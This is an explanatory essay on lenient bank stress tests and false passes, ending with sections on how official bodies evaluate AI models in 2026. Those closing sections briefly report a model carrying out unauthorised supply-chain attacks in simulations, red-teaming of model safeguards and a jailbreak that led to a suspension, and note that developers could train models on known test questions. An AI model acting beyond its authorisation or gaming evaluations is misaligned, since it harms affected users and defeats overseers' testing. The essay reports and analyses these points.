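Softness can sustain itself. Suppose the bank initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is strict, a 20% chance that it is lenient and a 60% chance that it is strategic, and that half of all loans are bad. If strategic regulators fail every bank with bad loans and no others, a bank that fails will put the chance of a strict regulator at

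0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 40%

If strategic regulators let half of the banks with bad loans pass, the chance rises to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 57%

The more lenient a bank expects a strategic regulator to be, the more a failed test will discourage it from lending, which gives the regulator another reason not to fail it. In the model, lenient and honest outcomes are both possible under some conditions, and the lenient one is always worse for society. In the version published in 2024, Shapiro and Zeng add that banks may also distort their lending in anticipation of the test.

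Shapiro and Zeng give the EU's 2016 test as an example of a soft test. It had no pass mark, covered about half as many banks as the previous one, and singled out only one as undercapitalised, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had already failed in 2014. The press later revealed that Deutsche Bank had received an exception to the rules that improved its result. Shapiro and Zeng don't claim that their theory explains why the Irish banks and Dexia passed, and suggest that the lack of a backstop may be a better explanation.

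One of their other results does help explain the AIB case. Tests become less informative when new capital is hard to find, because failing a bank achieves little if nobody will recapitalise it. This gives a supervisor without money a second reason to be lenient, even if depositors would never run.

US tests are considered tough because the Federal Reserve uses its own models and used to be able to fail a bank for poor risk management. But their tough recession scenarios did not reveal the risk from rising interest rates.

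### National supervisors and their own banks

In the European tests, national supervisors strongly influenced their own banks' results. In 2010 they chose the banks to be tested, supplied the property price paths and reviewed the loss estimates. A supervisor that is strict when its neighbours are lenient makes its own country's banks look worse than foreign ones, and may also reduce lending at home.

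The best evidence that this matters comes from the United States. Shapiro and Zeng cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that state regulators gave banks higher ratings than federal regulators did because they worried about the local economy, and that this led to more bank failures. Those were routine ratings, not stress tests, but the comparison is close to ideal because state and federal regulators examined the same banks.

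*EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019), the European Court of Auditors' audit of the 2018 test, found that the test had excluded certain risky banks and that its adverse scenario did not ensure a minimum severity for every country. It also found that the shock was milder than officials had first communicated, and that it fell mainly on several large economies, most of which had done quite well in the previous recession. According to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble*, the auditors criticised the European Banking Authority for relying heavily on national supervisors whom it lacked the resources to oversee. Representatives of those supervisors made the authority's key decisions.

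National loyalty does not always make supervisors lenient. Five of the seven banks that failed the 2010 test were Spanish, and the Irish authorities said they had applied higher loss rates than CEBS required.

### The case for leniency

A lenient test can also be the best one available. In *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024) model a supervisor who sees only an imperfect sign of a bank's health, and so will misjudge some banks wherever it sets the pass mark. After the test, a trader in the bank's shares decides how much to spend on researching the bank. The bank's short-term creditors then use the test result and the share price to decide whether to renew their loans.

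The trader has a good reason to investigate a bank that passes, because the bank will probably keep its funding and its shares are worth far more if it is sound than if it is not. A bank that fails loses its funding, so in the model its shares are worth nothing even if the supervisor was wrong, and the trader would earn nothing from research. Markets can therefore correct a false pass but not a false fail, and a supervisor who knows this should lower the pass mark and allow more false passes.

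Putting invented numbers into their equations shows how this works. In this example, half of all banks are sound and earn an average of 25% on their loans, while the others lose everything they lend. The supervisor gives each bank a resilience score between 0 and 1, and sound banks tend to score higher. Research is cheap enough that the trader discovers whether a bank is sound about 60% of the time, and the share price reveals what the trader knows in half of those cases.

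| | Best pass mark without traders (0.80) | Best pass mark with traders (0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound banks that pass and get funding | 36% | 43% |
| Unsound banks that pass | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Unsound banks that get funding | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The new pass mark is only slightly lower, but it gets many more sound banks funded, and the traders catch almost all of the additional false passes. Ding and colleagues do not recommend passing nearly every bank, because prices are unreliable and some unsound banks would keep their funding.

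They also find that the test should have just two grades, pass and fail. A bank slightly below the usual mark can borrow only if creditors can't distinguish it from stronger ones. Splitting the passing banks into strong and weak would also discourage traders from researching them. Traders would have little left to discover about the strong banks, and the weak ones would pay so much interest that their shares would be worth little.

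The harm done by failing sound banks strengthens the case for lenient tests. In this model, a sound bank that fails the test cannot lend. Dogra and Rhee (2017), in *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, describe another harm, which arises even if few sound banks fail. Banks that fear being failed unfairly choose the assets the regulator considers safe, so their holdings become more alike. If the regulator is wrong about those assets, many banks will be in trouble at once.

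But the argument for leniency relies on demanding assumptions. The bank's shares must trade publicly, and Ding and colleagues accept that their argument gives no reason to test a privately held bank leniently. Traders must also be free to bet against banks. Several European regulators restricted such bets during the debt crisis of 2011, the year Dexia passed its stress test. And traders must be able to find the problem. SVB had disclosed its bond losses, yet hardly any analysts recommended selling its shares.

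Creditors must also be able to leave without doing much damage. In the basic model, a bank that loses its funding repays its creditors in full and doesn't make its next investment. But when Dexia's creditors left, three governments had to break up the bank and guarantee its debts. Ding and colleagues also consider a version in which creditors are so nervous that they refuse to fund banks the supervisor wants to keep open. If creditors and the supervisor disagree widely enough, the presence of traders becomes a reason to make the test stricter. Europe in 2010 and 2011 looks more like this version than the basic one.

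Finally, the supervisor has to commit to a design, and everyone has to know how lenient it is. Investors then give a pass the little weight it deserves. CEBS presented its 2010 scenario as severe, so it can hardly claim this defence.

### Deliberate leniency and honest error

Aikman argues that officials do too little to challenge results that look implausible, though he says he is not accusing anyone of engineering results or choosing scenarios to avoid bad findings. He also attributes much of the problem to honest error. Banks' loss models rely on data from fairly calm periods, or from crises in which governments stepped in. Stress tests usually assume that funding markets stay open and that banks know in advance when the recession will end. The outdated model that cleared Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was also an honest mistake. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario probably was too, since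 it repeated a pattern used for years.

The leniency of the European tests of 2010 and 2011 looks more deliberate. France's audit court found that supervisors had knowingly accepted the first test's bias on government bonds, and Belgium's central bank openly described the second test's assumptions as a way to restore confidence. Officials knowingly chose some lenient assumptions, but that doesn't mean they expected Dexia to fail and passed it anyway.

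Statistical studies have looked for favouritism in the US tests. *Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) compared the Federal Reserve's projections with the banks' own. The gap was larger for the big trading banks than for others, by almost 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, so the Federal Reserve was harder on the banks with the most political weight. The study found no evidence that lobbying softened the numbers, but banks with connections to regulators were somewhat less likely to fail the part of the test that relied on judgement. Shapiro and Zeng, however, cite a 2020 study by Bird and colleagues which found that US tests were soft on large banks, and conclude that there is "little direct evidence" of regulators behaving strategically, though much indirect evidence.

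A test can also become lenient without any official wanting it to. Bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, and it responded by proposing to publish its models and scenarios for comment. Barr expects banks to object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements but not to those that understate their losses. Each round of comments could then weaken the test a little further. Informa Connect (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has frozen these capital requirements at their 2025 levels until 2027 while it revises the framework.

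Counting mistakes is not a reliable way to detect bias. Honest supervisors should be too harsh about as often as they are too lenient, but harsh mistakes are harder to see. A weak bank that passes the test and then collapses leads to inquiries, while a sound bank that fails the test and raises capital it didn't need just looks very safe afterwards. The Central Bank of Ireland's overestimate of losses on asset sales in 2011 came to light because the central bank later checked its own figures.

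## How one false pass weakens every other pass

When a bank collapses soon after passing a stress test, investors have reason to doubt the test. They therefore have less reason to trust the passes of other banks that took the same test, even if nothing about those banks has changed.

### The arithmetic of belief

In a hypothetical example, suppose 20 out of 100 banks are weak. A strict test that catches 80% of the weak banks and passes 95% of the sound ones would pass 4 weak banks and 76 sound ones, so 5% of the banks that pass would be weak. A lenient test that catches 10% of the weak banks and passes 99% of the sound ones would pass 18 weak banks and about 79 sound ones, so 18.5% of the banks that pass would be weak.

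Readers of the results don't know for certain which kind of test the supervisor ran. The number of failures is a clue, but in practice nobody knows how many banks are weak, so a handful of failures could mean either a lenient test or healthy banks. Suppose that a reader who has seen the results thinks there is a 20% chance that the test was lenient. The reader should then give each passing bank this chance of being weak:

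0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 18.5% = 7.7%

Now one of the passing banks collapses. A passing bank is 3.7 times as likely to be weak if the test was lenient (18.5% versus 5%), so the collapse multiplies the odds of leniency by 3.7. The reader's belief that the test was lenient rises from 20% to 48%, and the chance that each of the other passing banks is weak rises to 11.5%. After a second collapse, these figures rise to 77% and 15.5%.

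Without any test, the reader would have given every bank a 20% chance of being weak. A pass originally lowered that estimate by 12.3 percentage points, but after two collapses it lowers it by only 4.5.

If lenders refuse to fund any bank with more than a 10% chance of being weak, they will fund every passing bank before the first collapse and none after it. If the test was strict all along, 76 sound banks will lose their funding because of one mistake.

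How much harm a collapse does depends on what readers believed beforehand:

| Initial belief that the test was lenient | Initial doubt about each passing bank | Doubt after one collapse | Doubt after two collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 17.2% | 18.1% | 18.4% |

A false pass does the most damage when readers are unsure whether to trust the supervisor, as they are likely to be when it is new. A supervisor with a long record of strict tests can keep its credibility after a mistake, and readers who had already dismissed the test have little trust left to lose. CEBS and the European Banking Authority both faced this doubt as new authorities. *Why Were the EU-Wide Stress Tests Not Better Received?*, a chapter in a book on stress testing, notes that they had small staffs, no long record of credibility and limited power to challenge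 the figures they received. They also depended on the national supervisors who had made mistakes before the financial crisis.

The calculation assumes that, once a reader knows which test the supervisor ran, learning that one passing bank is weak gives no information about the others. It also assumes that only weak banks collapse, that their chance of collapse is the same whichever test they passed, and that the reader ignores the banks that have not collapsed.

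Real banks tend to be weak at the same time, because they own the same kinds of property loans or government bonds. One collapse therefore casts doubt on the others directly, even if everyone knows that the test was strict. Banks that survive restore some confidence. If every weak bank collapsed immediately, about nine survivors would cancel out one collapse. But a weak bank can last for years in good times, so each survival is usually much weaker evidence than that.

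### How investors took the 2010 results

A false pass can only destroy trust that people already had, and it is unclear how many people trusted the European stress test results of July 2010.

Share prices suggest that some did. The Irish Times reported that AIB was up 3.7% and Bank of Ireland 3.6% by mid-afternoon on the first trading day after the results. Tested banks elsewhere in Europe gained too. *Short term stock market effects of the disclosure of the second European* (2012) calculated their abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. These averaged 4.68% that day and 5.31% over the week.

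But investors can buy a bank's shares without believing that its pass proves it is sound. They may be relieved that it won't have to issue new shares, or they may have learned something useful from the data published with the result. The 2012 study supports the second explanation, because it found that the published data accounted for much of the rise and that the market took a far more pessimistic view of the banks' sensitivity to risk.

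Passing did not reassure traders about Deutsche Bank either, and its shares fell by 1.3%. It was one of six German banks that had not published the expected breakdown of their government debt holdings, and traders told The Irish Times that they were uncertain about what it held.

The financial press was scornful. The month after the results, Euromoney's *European banking* wrote that if anyone felt reassured, the magazine "would appreciate a draw of whatever it is they are smoking". It contrasted the €3.5 billion shortfall with the $75 billion that the Federal Reserve had told American banks to raise in 2009, and thought this demand had made the US test credible.

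After the Irish rescue, criticism spread from the Irish banks' passes to all the others. Prosser wrote in *The stress tests that meant nothing*, a column in The Independent, that the rescue hardly inspired confidence in the remaining results and that the exercise had ended up "undermining confidence in Europe's banks, rather than shoring it up". Doubt about the 2010 results also carried over to the 2011 tests before they took place. Rym Ayadi of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Risk.net, in *2011 stress tests will struggle for credibility, say experts*, that the 2010 tests were "either manipulated or very badly done".

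### The reactions of 2009 and 2011

The first US test had also met with suspicion. Some analysts expected a whitewash, and others feared the government would use the results to nationalise banks. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) measured abnormal returns over three days around each main announcement for the 18 tested groups with listed shares. Nine of these groups turned out to need capital.

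Over the three days around the results, shares in the nine banks that needed capital rose by an average of 12.8%, and shares in the other nine by 3.1%. Investors had expected a total shortfall of $100–200 billion and it came to $75 billion, which would explain why the banks that did worse gained more. After Peristiani and colleagues adjusted for the shortfall investors had expected at each bank, larger shortfalls went with lower returns. They concluded that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much.

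Share prices moved most in late February, more than two months before the results. Officials explained how the government would supply capital, and Bernanke indicated that they would not use the test to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks that later proved short of capital rose by 24.6%, and shares in the others rose by 1.9%. These averages are rough because they cover only 18 banks, but they suggest that much of the recovery came from the promise of support. Investors would probably not have responded the same way to a test without that promise, like the European one.

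*How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compared US and EU tests from 2009 to 2013. Bank shares typically gained, most of all in 2009. The 2011 test was the only EU-wide one to produce a significant negative reaction.

Events in 2010 and 2011 fit the arithmetic. Shares rose after the 2010 results, then Irish banks that had passed needed rescue, and shares fell after the 2011 results. They fell even though the 2011 test was better, with a harsher scenario and far more published data. But this is only one case, and the government debt crisis was getting worse in July 2011, which could explain the fall without any loss of trust in stress tests. Candelon and Sy's broader comparison gives some support to the idea that trust mattered. They suggest that how authorities govern a test can matter more to investors than the pass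 mark or the amount of data.

However, investors did not ignore the 2011 results. The European Banking Authority published about 3,400 data points on each of the 90 banks. In *Supervisors as information producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) found that investors had not been able to anticipate the results and that the test gave them valuable information.

*Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012) compared tested banks with similar untested firms and reached a more mixed conclusion. After the 2011 results, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed moderately for the tested banks' shares and debt, a sign that well-informed traders had less of an advantage over others. But the prices of options and default insurance showed that investors had become less certain what the banks were worth. Ellahie could not tell whether the cause was poor information in the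 test or the worsening debt crisis.

Ellahie also found that the detailed figures on what each bank had lent, and where, helped predict how its shares and default insurance moved. The two studies disagree about some of these data. Petrella and Resti found that holdings of government debt stopped mattering once they accounted for other differences between the banks. But both studies found that investors, including those who thought the test too easy, used the information in it.

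### Believing a pass and ignoring it

A false pass does different kinds of harm to people who believe it and people who have stopped listening.

Many professional investors gave the results little weight from the start. Ellahie quotes JP Morgan analysts who called the 2011 adverse scenario "relatively mild for a recession scenario" and thought it had limited relevance for share prices because the market was already considering tougher requirements. A false pass from that test would not have cost such investors much.

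The best evidence that people took a pass at face value concerns officials and the banks themselves. France's audit court found that the 2010 results had reassured Dexia, the governments and the European Commission. On the first trading day after those results, Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the meetings of euro area finance ministers, told reporters that the results showed the banking landscape was "sufficiently robust". These people could have acted on a warning, but they lost time because of the false pass.

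People who ignore a test avoid being misled by a false pass, but they also lose the information that true passes provide. A sound bank gains nothing from passing if its lenders ignore the result, and the supervisor's next result will not reassure anyone even if it is right. The Central Bank of Ireland was in this position when it hired BlackRock. Such outside checks are expensive, and a trusted supervisor would have needed fewer of them.

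Low trust in a test is sometimes justified. If the 2010 test was as lenient as the Irish cases suggest, the analysts who discounted it were right, and restoring their confidence without changing the test would have made them worse off. European officials needed to improve the tests and then persuade people that the tests had improved.

### Repairing the tests after Dexia

On 26 October 2011, just over two weeks after the announcement of Dexia's break-up, EU leaders agreed to a new capital exercise. Banks had to value their government bonds at September 2011 market prices and then reach a Core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, with no adverse scenario applied. Using market prices closed the gap that had left most of Dexia's bond losses out of its capital ratio.

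Dexia's result was very different under the new measure. In July, it had a ratio of 10.4% after two years of simulated recession. The National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* later reported a €6.3 billion shortfall without any recession, although the figure was notional because governments were already restructuring the group. Market valuation explains only part of the difference, since the summer's losses and the higher target also contributed. Still, both figures would have been useful to a reader in July.

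The exercise covered 71 banks. According to the National Bank of Belgium, the new buffer was meant to reassure markets that banks could withstand a range of shocks, and explicitly not to cover losses on government debt. The authorities were again trying to reassure markets, but this time by asking banks for more capital.

A more thorough repair came in 2014. Before that year's stress test, the ECB reviewed whether banks had valued their loans properly, and it took charge of checking the test results. Europe had also created some shared resources for rescuing banks. Of 123 banks, 25 failed the combined review and stress test, with a shortfall of about €25 billion.

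### Checking a test against what happened

More failures don't prove that a test is accurate. The adverse scenario almost never happens, so nobody can compare its projected losses with real ones. Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017) found a way to check accuracy despite this in *Back-testing European stress tests*.

Each bank in the 2014 test projected its losses in a baseline and an adverse scenario, and the difference between the two projections shows how sensitive it thought its loans were to the economy. Suppose a bank projects that it will lose 0.3% of its loans in a year when the economy grows by 2%, and 0.6% in a year when the economy shrinks by 1%. It therefore expects to lose about another 0.1% for each point that growth falls. If the economy actually grows by 1%, the bank should lose about 0.4%, and its accounts will show whether it did. Camara and colleagues used a more elaborate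 version of this calculation that combined growth, inflation and unemployment, country by country.

For the 2014 test, these predictions explained 43% of the variation in how far banks' losses differed from the baseline projection in 2014, and 21% in 2015. When Camara and colleagues applied the same approach to the 2011 test, the predictions explained about 7% in the first year and 1% in the second. The 2011 baseline had also been too optimistic. When one bank projected losses one point higher than another's, its actual losses were about 1.8 points higher.

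This is good evidence that the tests improved, though the 2011 data were less detailed, which may account for part of the difference. The study also leaves out 32 banks that had received state support and were restructuring, a group in which one might expect to find false passes. Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than the baseline on average, so the study could not show how the estimates would hold up in a deep recession. It also checks only loan losses, which would not have revealed Dexia's problem with cash.

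Two of the three economists worked for the French banking supervisor. The third, Thomas Philippon, helped develop the theory that governments with a backstop run more informative tests, and the three interpret their results as support for it. They still reported the unwelcome finding that banks in countries with weaker banking systems had underestimated their losses. Relative to the average error for all banks, Italian banks' losses exceeded predictions by 0.79% of their loans, and Spanish banks' by 0.31%. German and French banks lost less than predicted. The Italian error is large, since the median bank's total losses in a year were about 0.5% of its loans.

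Camara and colleagues found no similar bias in the scenarios, and no bias in favour of large or state-owned banks. But a test that is lenient in weak countries is still likely to produce false passes, even if it is accurate on average, because the weak banks are in those countries.

### The case for permanent disbelief

Kevin Dowd, a finance professor at Durham University, rejects stress tests altogether. His article *Central Bank Stress Tests* (2015), published in the journal of the free-market Cato Institute, calls the 2014 European test "widely discredited" and compares official stress tests to an exam with easy questions and a low pass mark. His example is the Bank of England's 2014 test, in which the banks' average capital ratio fell from 10% to 7.3%, still above the pass mark of 4.5%. He argues that the British banking system would have failed under the higher minimum ratios that new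 international rules were introducing.

Dowd's more fundamental argument is that a central bank has the job of maintaining confidence in the banking system, so it could never announce that the system was very weak. Everyone knows this, he argues, and the tests lack credibility "because only a reassuring answer is ever to be allowed". If he is right, a pass contains no information. In the invented example, a test that passed every bank would leave the chance that a bank is weak at 20%, the same as before the test.

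The US test of 2009 and the Irish test of 2011 both reported large shortfalls, which contradicts the strong version of this claim. Dowd's argument, like Aikman's, is more convincing for tests run in calm times.

He also cites Iceland, where an IMF stress test in August 2008 suggested that the banks were resilient, but they collapsed that October. The IMF did not supervise those banks and had no supervisory failure to hide, so even an outside tester can make the same mistake.

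Later evidence from share prices does not suggest that investors completely disbelieved the test results either. *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020) looked at 12 US and European tests between 2010 and 2018. On the day of the results, the average abnormal return was 0.50% for banks that passed and −1.74% for banks that failed. In the published version, 361 of the 392 results were passes, so there were few fails. ECB (2022) found that abnormal returns were 0.34 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point in a bank's projected capital ratio.

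Prices would not move like this if investors ignored the tests, but the small reward for passing suggests that they treat a pass as only modestly good news. This is compatible with the invented example, in which leniency makes a pass much less informative but has a smaller effect on a fail. Of the banks that fail the strict test, 80% are weak, compared with 71% of those that fail the lenient one.

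### A test without a pass mark

In 2016, the European Banking Authority stopped using a pass mark in its stress tests. Banks could no longer receive a false pass in the literal sense, but people still drew conclusions about which banks were safe.

*In EU stress tests, everyone's a loser*, a Risk.net commentary on the 2018 results, compared the test to an exam that nobody could fail and graded the banks from the published data. No bank's capital ratio fell below the regulatory minimum, but five banks, including Barclays and Deutsche Bank, fell below a leverage ratio of 3%. The commentary also described the scenario as uneven, with output falling over three years by 3.3% in Germany but only 0.2% in Ireland. A mild scenario had already hidden weaknesses in Irish banks.

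The European Court of Auditors found in a 2019 audit that the European Banking Authority had made its stress test results harder to interpret than necessary. The authority had published an unprecedented amount of data but left out each bank's capital requirement and the number of banks that would have breached theirs. A reader could see that a bank would end the scenario with a capital ratio of, say, 9%, but not whether its supervisor required 8% or 10%. The authority also didn't explain that a bank might have lost little capital because its country's scenario was mild. In Greece, Spain and Cyprus, unemployment fell even in the adverse scenario.

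The auditors also doubted that the authority could have caught a mistaken result. It had about seven full-time staff for the 2018 test, and a large bank could submit up to 900,000 data points. Its statistical checks flagged banks with unusual figures. The auditors pointed out that this could distract from the more serious cases of banks whose figures should have looked unusual but didn't. A weak bank with a false pass would be one of those cases.

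They recorded a few cases in which banks turned out to be short of capital soon after the authority published its results. They also found that some supervisors and banks had described the results too positively, even though the authority had stopped announcing passes.

By the 2025 test, the European Banking Authority had answered one of these criticisms by reporting how the banks compared with their requirements. But European banks still estimate their own losses under rules that limit their choices, and supervisors check the results, according to *Ten years of bank stress tests in Europe and the United State* (Camara, 2025).

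Those results were reassuring, and the banks' higher profits may well justify them. Once banks have reported a few years of actual losses, economists could repeat the 2017 back-test on the 2025 projections to see whether banks in weaker countries are still underestimating their losses.

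## What official AI evaluations declare and who relies on them

The European Banking Authority stopped announcing passes in 2016, but people still used its results to judge which banks were safe. Public bodies that test AI systems have mostly avoided announcing passes. As of December 2026, none of the main official schemes declares a tested system safe, and some publish almost nothing.

| | Who tests, and against what | What the public sees | Closest thing to a pass |
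|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers, with confidential tests of their own | Selected results | None |
| US testing centre | Government researchers, with tests of their own | No new reports | Praise that developers pass on |
| US pre-release framework | Federal agencies, with a classified benchmark of hacking ability | The executive order, but not the framework | A reported "green light" for one model |
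| White House accord | Auditors whom six companies choose and pay | Deadlines for hiring them | None so far |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself, against the Act's requirements | A declaration of conformity and a CE mark | The declaration, once the duties apply |

### What Britain's institute disclaims

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its researchers test advanced models before and after release. They look for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and they try to get past the models' safeguards.

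The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. It gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and takes no responsibility for what they release. It calls itself a "secondary check", not a regulator. Since being renamed the AI Security Institute, it has said that it considers the science "too nascent" for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

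These disclaimers are better than the caveats that accompanied Dexia's result, because they reject the conclusion that readers are likely to draw. The results themselves are not very reassuring either. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving, but every system the AI Security Institute had tested remained vulnerable. In September 2026, the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

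But the institute publishes only some of its results, and it keeps its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests. If it has published nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the model did well, wasn't tested, or had results too sensitive to release.

### What the United States keeps secret

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published in June, described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on what leading models can do. Congress began asking why in August, and the centre still wasn't publishing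 its research in November, according to an Associated Press story from that month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

That June the president also signed an executive order on testing models before release, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a process with three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
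2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and does not provide for a pass or a certificate. The "covered" label means that a model is good at hacking, and a model below the threshold could still be dangerous in ways a hacking benchmark doesn't measure.

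The detailed framework might say more about what a result means, but the White House has not published it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing its metrics or when companies would start using it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. The government released 132 pages after the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

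There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers would help criminals, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Banking supervisors face the second problem too. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a test was lenient. Outsiders who doubted the 2010 bank tests could at least look up how far the tests assumed Irish house prices would fall.

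### Auditors and conformity marks

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. The audits have no completion date, so there may be none to rely on for some time.

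In the Fortune opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) described a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, even though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

Of the five schemes, only the EU's is formally a certification. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider checks its own system. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices, can need an independent assessor, called a notified body. The provider then signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and attaches a CE mark, which also appears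 on products such as toys and kettles.

These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. When they do, the declaration will mean that a system meets a list of legal requirements for a particular use. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that require no CE mark. A recruitment tool could therefore carry the mark even though nobody has certified the language model inside it for any other use, and a buyer could easily miss that distinction.

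### Who has treated a result as clearance

Documented cases are few, and the clearest come from developers' own publicity. The best example concerns Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's only quick way to comply was to switch both off for everyone. The company believed that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited official testing in the company's defence. It said that the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

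Anthropic used these tests to argue that the government should not have withdrawn the model, which is close to treating them as clearance. But it did not claim that the tests had cleared the model, and it acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks existed and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The government had taken part in the testing but evidently did not find it persuasive.

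When Anthropic redeployed the model, its *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* said, again according to Anthropic, that the researchers had "described them as" extraordinarily strong. This turned the developer's account of what officials agreed with into the officials' own description. Readers could not easily check either version because CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing. The praise also concerned only the safeguards, and a model with strong safeguards can still be unsafe.

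OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to receiving an actual pass. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this as de facto government approval. Officials may only have meant that they had no further objection, but a customer who read the Axios story could reasonably think that officials had checked the model and found it safe.

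There is less evidence about buyers. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that procurement teams may at first have seen the institute as an easy way to tell which models had been through government tests. It warns that the organisation using a system remains responsible for how the system behaves. The concern is plausible, but the article names no company that skipped its own checks because of an official test.

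Public examples of insurers or courts relying on official AI evaluations are hard to find. But insurers may be tempted to use them as a cheap way to sort customers by risk, and a company sued over an AI system's mistake might cite them to show that it chose the system carefully. Legislators have so far mostly complained that they can't see the results.

### What a government could do with a model that failed

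In a study for Microsoft, Kathryn Judge puts great weight on what supervisors can do after a bad result. She attributes the rigour of the 2009 US stress test to its backstop, the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury, and argues that regulators without a backstop hesitate to reveal bad news.

A government can supply a weak bank with capital overnight, but a dangerous AI model needs better safeguards or different training, which usually only its developer can provide. The nearest equivalent to a capital backstop is the power to keep the model off the market until the developer has fixed it.

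The order against Anthropic is good evidence that the US government has some power of this kind. It took offline a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests than before. This resembles a bank failing a stress test, raising capital and reopening.

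It was a poor backstop in other ways. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have gone further and created a licensing system without new or existing statutory authority, and that the courts would have stopped it. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses.

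Holding back a model before release causes much less disruption than restricting it afterwards. The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days and took nothing away from existing users, whereas the order against Anthropic disrupted every customer of two models. AI testers can examine a model before it has users, when a bad result can't start a run. Bank supervisors almost never get to test a bank before it has depositors, so honesty ought to be easier for AI testers than it was for CEBS. That advantage disappears after release, and no order can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

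The US government has shown that it can take a model offline within hours, and it publishes almost nothing. Britain's institute cannot block a release, but it has published an unflattering finding about one of the world's leading models. So far, then, the government with more power over failed models has been less frank, the opposite of what we would expect if Judge's argument applied directly to AI. Two countries are too few to test a theory, and national security explains much of the American silence. But the British case suggests that a tester can also be frank when its results trigger no action, because it has less damage to contain and so less reason to hide bad news.

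Microsoft drew a different lesson from Judge and the seven other case studies it commissioned. Its summary groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity as fields where tests may serve more to provide insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. That only partly describes bank stress tests, since supervisors still use the results when they set capital requirements. Microsoft also develops AI, so it would be subject to any enforcement based on AI tests.

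### Pressures on the testers

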